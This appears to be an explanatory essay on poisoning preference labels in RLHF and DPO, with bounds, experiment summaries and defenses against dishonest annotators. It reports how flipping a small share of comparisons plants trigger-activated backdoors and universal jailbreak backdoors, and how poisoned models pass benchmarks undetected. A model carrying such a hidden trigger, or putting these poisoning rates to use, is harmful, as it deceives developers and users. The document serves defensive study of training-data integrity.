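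For dishonest annotators, the relevant bounds are therefore those of order dC or dε. Developers rarely know the value of C. According to *PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024), model owners usually lack a full record of how their comparisons were produced.

### Where theory and practice differ

It is hard to say what the number of features d should be for a language model. In their tests of trimmed DPO, Yang and colleagues described each answer with 384 numbers. If 384 arms shared no features and the best one won 75 percent of its comparisons, a post-action adversary could hide it for the whole game by flipping the results of about 0.13 percent of all comparisons. Real answers share many features, so counting every feature makes the bounds too pessimistic.

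The bounds are too optimistic because they assume that the features are fixed and that rewards are linear in them. A language model learns its features from data, some of which may be corrupt, and it may be unable to represent the true rewards. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) gives an example in which DPO makes the model worse, even with unlimited honest comparisons and perfect optimization. Fitting an accurate reward model first would have improved the language model. DPO's result in the example depends on how often each pair appears in the data, so someone could do harm by changing which pairs people compare, without falsifying any labels.

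The bounds are too pessimistic because the penalty for moving away from the starting model can limit the damage from a wrong reward. With a penalty of strength β, the best policy multiplies the starting model's probability of each answer by a factor proportional to e^(reward/β). Flipping 5 percent of the comparisons between two equally good answers can create a false reward difference of 0.2, which changes the odds between them by a factor of e^(0.2/β). This factor is 1.2 for β = 1 and 2.7 for β = 0.2, the value in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. It is almost 500 million for β = 0.01, the value in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), although real training would stop long before the odds changed that much. A weak penalty therefore offers little protection by itself.

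The bounds also assume that the adversary can put its flips wherever they do the most harm. In the earlier example that compared ten answers with a reference, an adversary with 1 percent of the labels could corrupt a tenth of the comparisons for any one answer. But if the developer knows the annotators and assigns pairs to them at random, dishonest annotators who supply 1 percent of all labels will supply only about 1 percent of the labels for each answer. They can then move an answer's win rate by about one percentage point instead of ten, so the factor d disappears.

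Repeated labels help for a similar reason. Suppose three annotators label each pair, the majority decides, and 1 percent of annotators are dishonest. Only about three pairs in 10,000 will have two or more dishonest annotators. A single dishonest annotator can still change the result if the honest ones disagree. If each honest annotator picks the better answer with probability 75 percent, one dishonest vote lowers that answer's chance of winning the majority from 84 to 56 percent.

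Filters that remove suspicious labels reduce C before training starts, but they also remove some uncorrupted labels. In the language model tests in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, at most half of the comparisons that the method flagged as flipped had actually been flipped, so the method gives flagged comparisons less weight instead of reversing them.

The bounds greatly understate harm on rare prompts because such harm barely changes average regret. If a model gives an answer worth 0 instead of 1 once in 10,000 prompts, its average reward falls by only 0.0001. The average over the worst thousandth of outcomes, the kind of measure that Ni and Lai use, falls by 0.1.

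Even that measure can miss a backdoor, a hidden behavior that a particular word or phrase triggers. The trigger may never occur in ordinary use, but an attacker who knows it can add it to every prompt. The attacker may also have supplied all the training data containing the trigger, in which case no uncorrupted comparison contradicts the corrupted ones.

### What poisoned labels have done in experiments

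In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), a tenth of the pairs in a DPO dataset favored an answer with a negative view of AI over a similar answer without it. Two language models trained on this dataset learned to rank the planted answer higher on nearly all the poisoned pairs, but they expressed the view only somewhat more often on new prompts. Their scores on a benchmark of helpfulness and harmlessness still improved, so a developer who checked only the benchmark would not have noticed the problem.

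In earlier backdoor experiments, Rando and Tramèr (2023, *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*) altered comparisons for Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. Altering 212 comparisons, or 0.5 percent, reduced the reward model's accuracy at recognizing the safer answer from 75 to 44 percent when the trigger was present. Without the trigger, its accuracy held up even when they altered 10 percent.

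The language model itself was harder to corrupt. About 5 percent of the comparisons had to be false for the backdoor to survive reinforcement learning, although fewer were enough if training lasted longer or the attack targeted a single topic. DPO trains the language model directly on the comparisons, so an attacker doesn't have to corrupt a separate reward model first. *SAFER* (2025) cites a 2024 experiment in which poisoning 0.5 percent of the data was enough to plant a backdoor through DPO.

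Fu and colleagues compared 22 models, mostly using DPO. In one attack, they altered 3 percent of the comparisons so that a trigger would make the model mention a particular company or political topic. Across four targets, the mention rate rose by an average of less than one percentage point in the most resistant model and 82 points in the most vulnerable. Larger models were not consistently safer. In a second attack, they altered 5 percent of another dataset. With the trigger present, helpfulness scores fell by 21 to 58 points, depending on the model, but honesty scores fell by at most 12. Without the trigger, the models' behavior usually changed by less than 2 percent.

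Fu and colleagues also tried the loss function from *Provably Robust DPO*, which corrects for random flips. On a Llama 2 model, helpfulness and harmlessness scores fell by an average of 28.6 points, compared with 30.0 for ordinary DPO. The small difference is unsurprising because the correction assumes that errors are equally likely in either direction, while these errors all favored the worse answer.

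Attacks do not always make a model less safe. In *RLHFPoison*, reversed rankings made a model write longer answers, which take more computation to produce, but did not harm its safety training.

Models can withstand far more random errors than targeted ones. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 19,852 comparisons after randomly flipping 10, 20 or 30 percent of the labels. Its answers still won 53 to 55 percent of the time against those of a model trained with ordinary DPO on unflipped labels. However, in *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025), the performance of ordinary DPO fell rapidly as more labels were flipped, while methods designed for noisy labels held up better.

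### Does the share or the number of false labels matter?

Fu and colleagues varied the altered share from 0.01 to 5 percent and found that the logarithm of the mention rate rose roughly linearly with that share. For one model and target, each extra percentage point multiplied the rate by about 4.7. By this formula, altering 0.1 percent of the data raises the mention rate by only about a sixth, from a starting point well below 0.1 percent. That suggests a much smaller effect than their conclusion that even very little poisoned data can change a model's behavior substantially. The formula is only a rough guide, however, because at 3 percent it predicts a mention rate of about 6 percent, while the rate rose by 65 percentage points in the main experiment.

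These results do not show whether the share or the number of false comparisons matters. Fu and colleagues, like Rando and Tramèr, altered more and more of a given dataset, so the share and the number rose together. An experiment could separate them by adding honest comparisons while keeping the number of false ones fixed.

Theory suggests that the share of corrupted comparisons is what matters if the attacker wants to change behavior that the honest data also cover. In *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025) derive bounds on how many false comparisons an attacker must add to impose a chosen policy. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) say in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* that this number grows in proportion to the size of the original dataset. They also prove a minimum number of flipped labels, which rises with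 how strongly the honest data push the model away from the attacker's policy. Doubling the number of similar honest comparisons about doubles this push, so the attacker needs about twice as many flips.

The defense in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Bukharin et al., 2024) fits this pattern. Under some technical conditions, it recovers the true reward if the share of false labels shrinks to zero as the dataset grows.

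A fixed number of false labels might be enough to create a backdoor even in a model trained on a much larger dataset, if the trigger never appears in the prompts of honest comparisons. Adding more honest comparisons would then not directly counteract the false ones.

### Why disagreement is not corruption

In the dataset that Rando and Tramèr used, a single annotator wrote each prompt and chose between the two answers, so the data cannot show how often two people would disagree. The closest available figure comes from a reward model trained on unaltered labels, which matched the annotators' choices on 73 percent of new pairs, about as well as the best models on that dataset at the time. The other 27 percent include both honest differences of opinion and the model's mistakes.

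Disagreement between annotators does not have to count towards C. In the Bradley-Terry model, an answer that wins 73 percent of its comparisons loses the other 27 percent even if every annotator is honest. If every pair were like this, a reward model with the true rewards would still predict only 73 percent of the labels correctly, and two honest annotators would agree on only 61 percent of pairs. Setting the contamination rate ε to 0.27 would count this ordinary noise as an attack. With d = 8 features, dε would be about 2.2, which is more than the largest possible loss per round in win probability.

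Some honest errors resemble an attack because they consistently favor the wrong answer. *When Human Preferences Flip* models errors that depend on features of the answers, such as their length.

Disagreement also makes an attack harder to detect. Suppose two honest annotators disagree on 27 percent of pairs, and an attacker flips a random 1 percent of the labels. If the developer has trusted people relabel a random sample, the attack will raise their rate of disagreement with the original labels by less than half a percentage point. Distinguishing this increase from chance with reasonable confidence takes about 84,000 new labels, roughly twice the size of the dataset that Rando and Tramèr poisoned. The developer must also know the honest rate of disagreement very precisely.

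### Defenses for learners that collect their own comparisons

*Human Feedback Attack on Online RLHF* (Yang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker who wants the learner to adopt a particular policy. As in the earlier two-arm argument, the learner's efficiency helps the attacker, and the number of attacks grows more slowly than the number of rounds.

The defense repeatedly compares each sequence of actions with a fixed reference and raises the observed win rate to allow for possible flips. This requires knowing the maximum number of answers the attacker can flip per sequence. Without such a limit, no defense is possible, because the attacker could replace every answer.

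In a simulated grid world, the defended learner took the best action 97.72 percent of the time under attack, the same as an undefended learner without an attack. But the attack was extremely mild. The paper's formulas and settings imply that the attacker flips about 5 million of roughly 8 trillion comparisons per sequence, or one in 1.6 million. The result is therefore almost no evidence about an attacker who controls even 0.1 percent of the labels. The test also requires more comparisons than any group of people could supply.

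Ni and Lai's method needs only one comparison per episode. Like RCDB, it gives less weight to uncertain comparisons and needs an upper limit on C. They tested it in a small simulation with two features, 6,000 episodes and 20 flipped comparisons, where the goal was to improve the worst fifth of outcomes. Under four different attacks, its average regret was between 2,600 and 2,700, about half that of an unweighted version that allowed for the same number of flips. When the learner also had to find out how its actions affected the environment, regret was about 3,600 with weights and 6,000 without.

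A third version, which did not account for corruption, sometimes had lower regret over the 6,000 episodes than either protected version because it explored less. But only the protected versions had a valid guarantee, and the third version's estimates became unreliable as the number of flips grew. With 80 flips, its range of plausible rewards excluded the true reward in all ten trials.

### Should developers plan for the worst case?

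The best reason to use the bounds is that they hold for every training method, so a developer who wants a better guarantee has to change how people collect and check the labels. An attacker also doesn't need to choose conversations carefully. Rando and Tramèr found that altering random conversations worked about as well as altering the most harmful ones. A poisoned model can do well on ordinary tests, so it isn't safe to wait for signs of damage.

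The opposing argument is that the adversary in the proofs is much too powerful, because it can flip any label, while a dishonest annotator controls only a small part of the data. Yang and colleagues describe their main test of trimming, with 30 percent of labels flipped, as a severe stress test and not an estimate of how common attacks are. On three datasets, trimming combined with regularization kept the policy closer to the one from clean labels than ordinary DPO did when 20 to 30 percent of labels were false. With fewer false labels, however, the defense could do more damage than the attack.

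The second argument is a good reason not to choose a training method that assumes a large attack when there is no evidence of one. It is a much weaker reason to avoid changes to data collection that leave honest labels intact. The bounds predict the damage to a particular language model poorly, but they show which quantities a developer should try to reduce.

Developers can reduce the number of corrupted labels (C or ε) by limiting each annotator's share of the labels and assigning pairs at random. Rando and Tramèr also suggest having one group write the prompts and another judge the answers, which prevents the judges from planting a trigger in the prompts. These measures work less well if one attacker controls many accounts.

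**Trusted re-labeling (C or ε).** Checking a random tenth of the dataset removes only about a tenth of the false labels. Checking rare prompts where mistakes would be serious is more efficient. If an attacker has flipped labels only in one dangerous topic that makes up 1 percent of the data, re-labeling that topic removes all the flips with a tenth as many checks.

Comparing answers of similar quality makes the comparisons less lopsided (κ), which limits how far flipped labels can distort the estimated reward difference. But honest annotators disagree more about such pairs, so false labels are harder to spot.

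Lowering the effective dimension d, so that the reward model relies on fewer independent features, leaves an attacker fewer poorly covered features to exploit. But a model with too few features cannot represent what people want, and that error remains even if no labels are corrupted.
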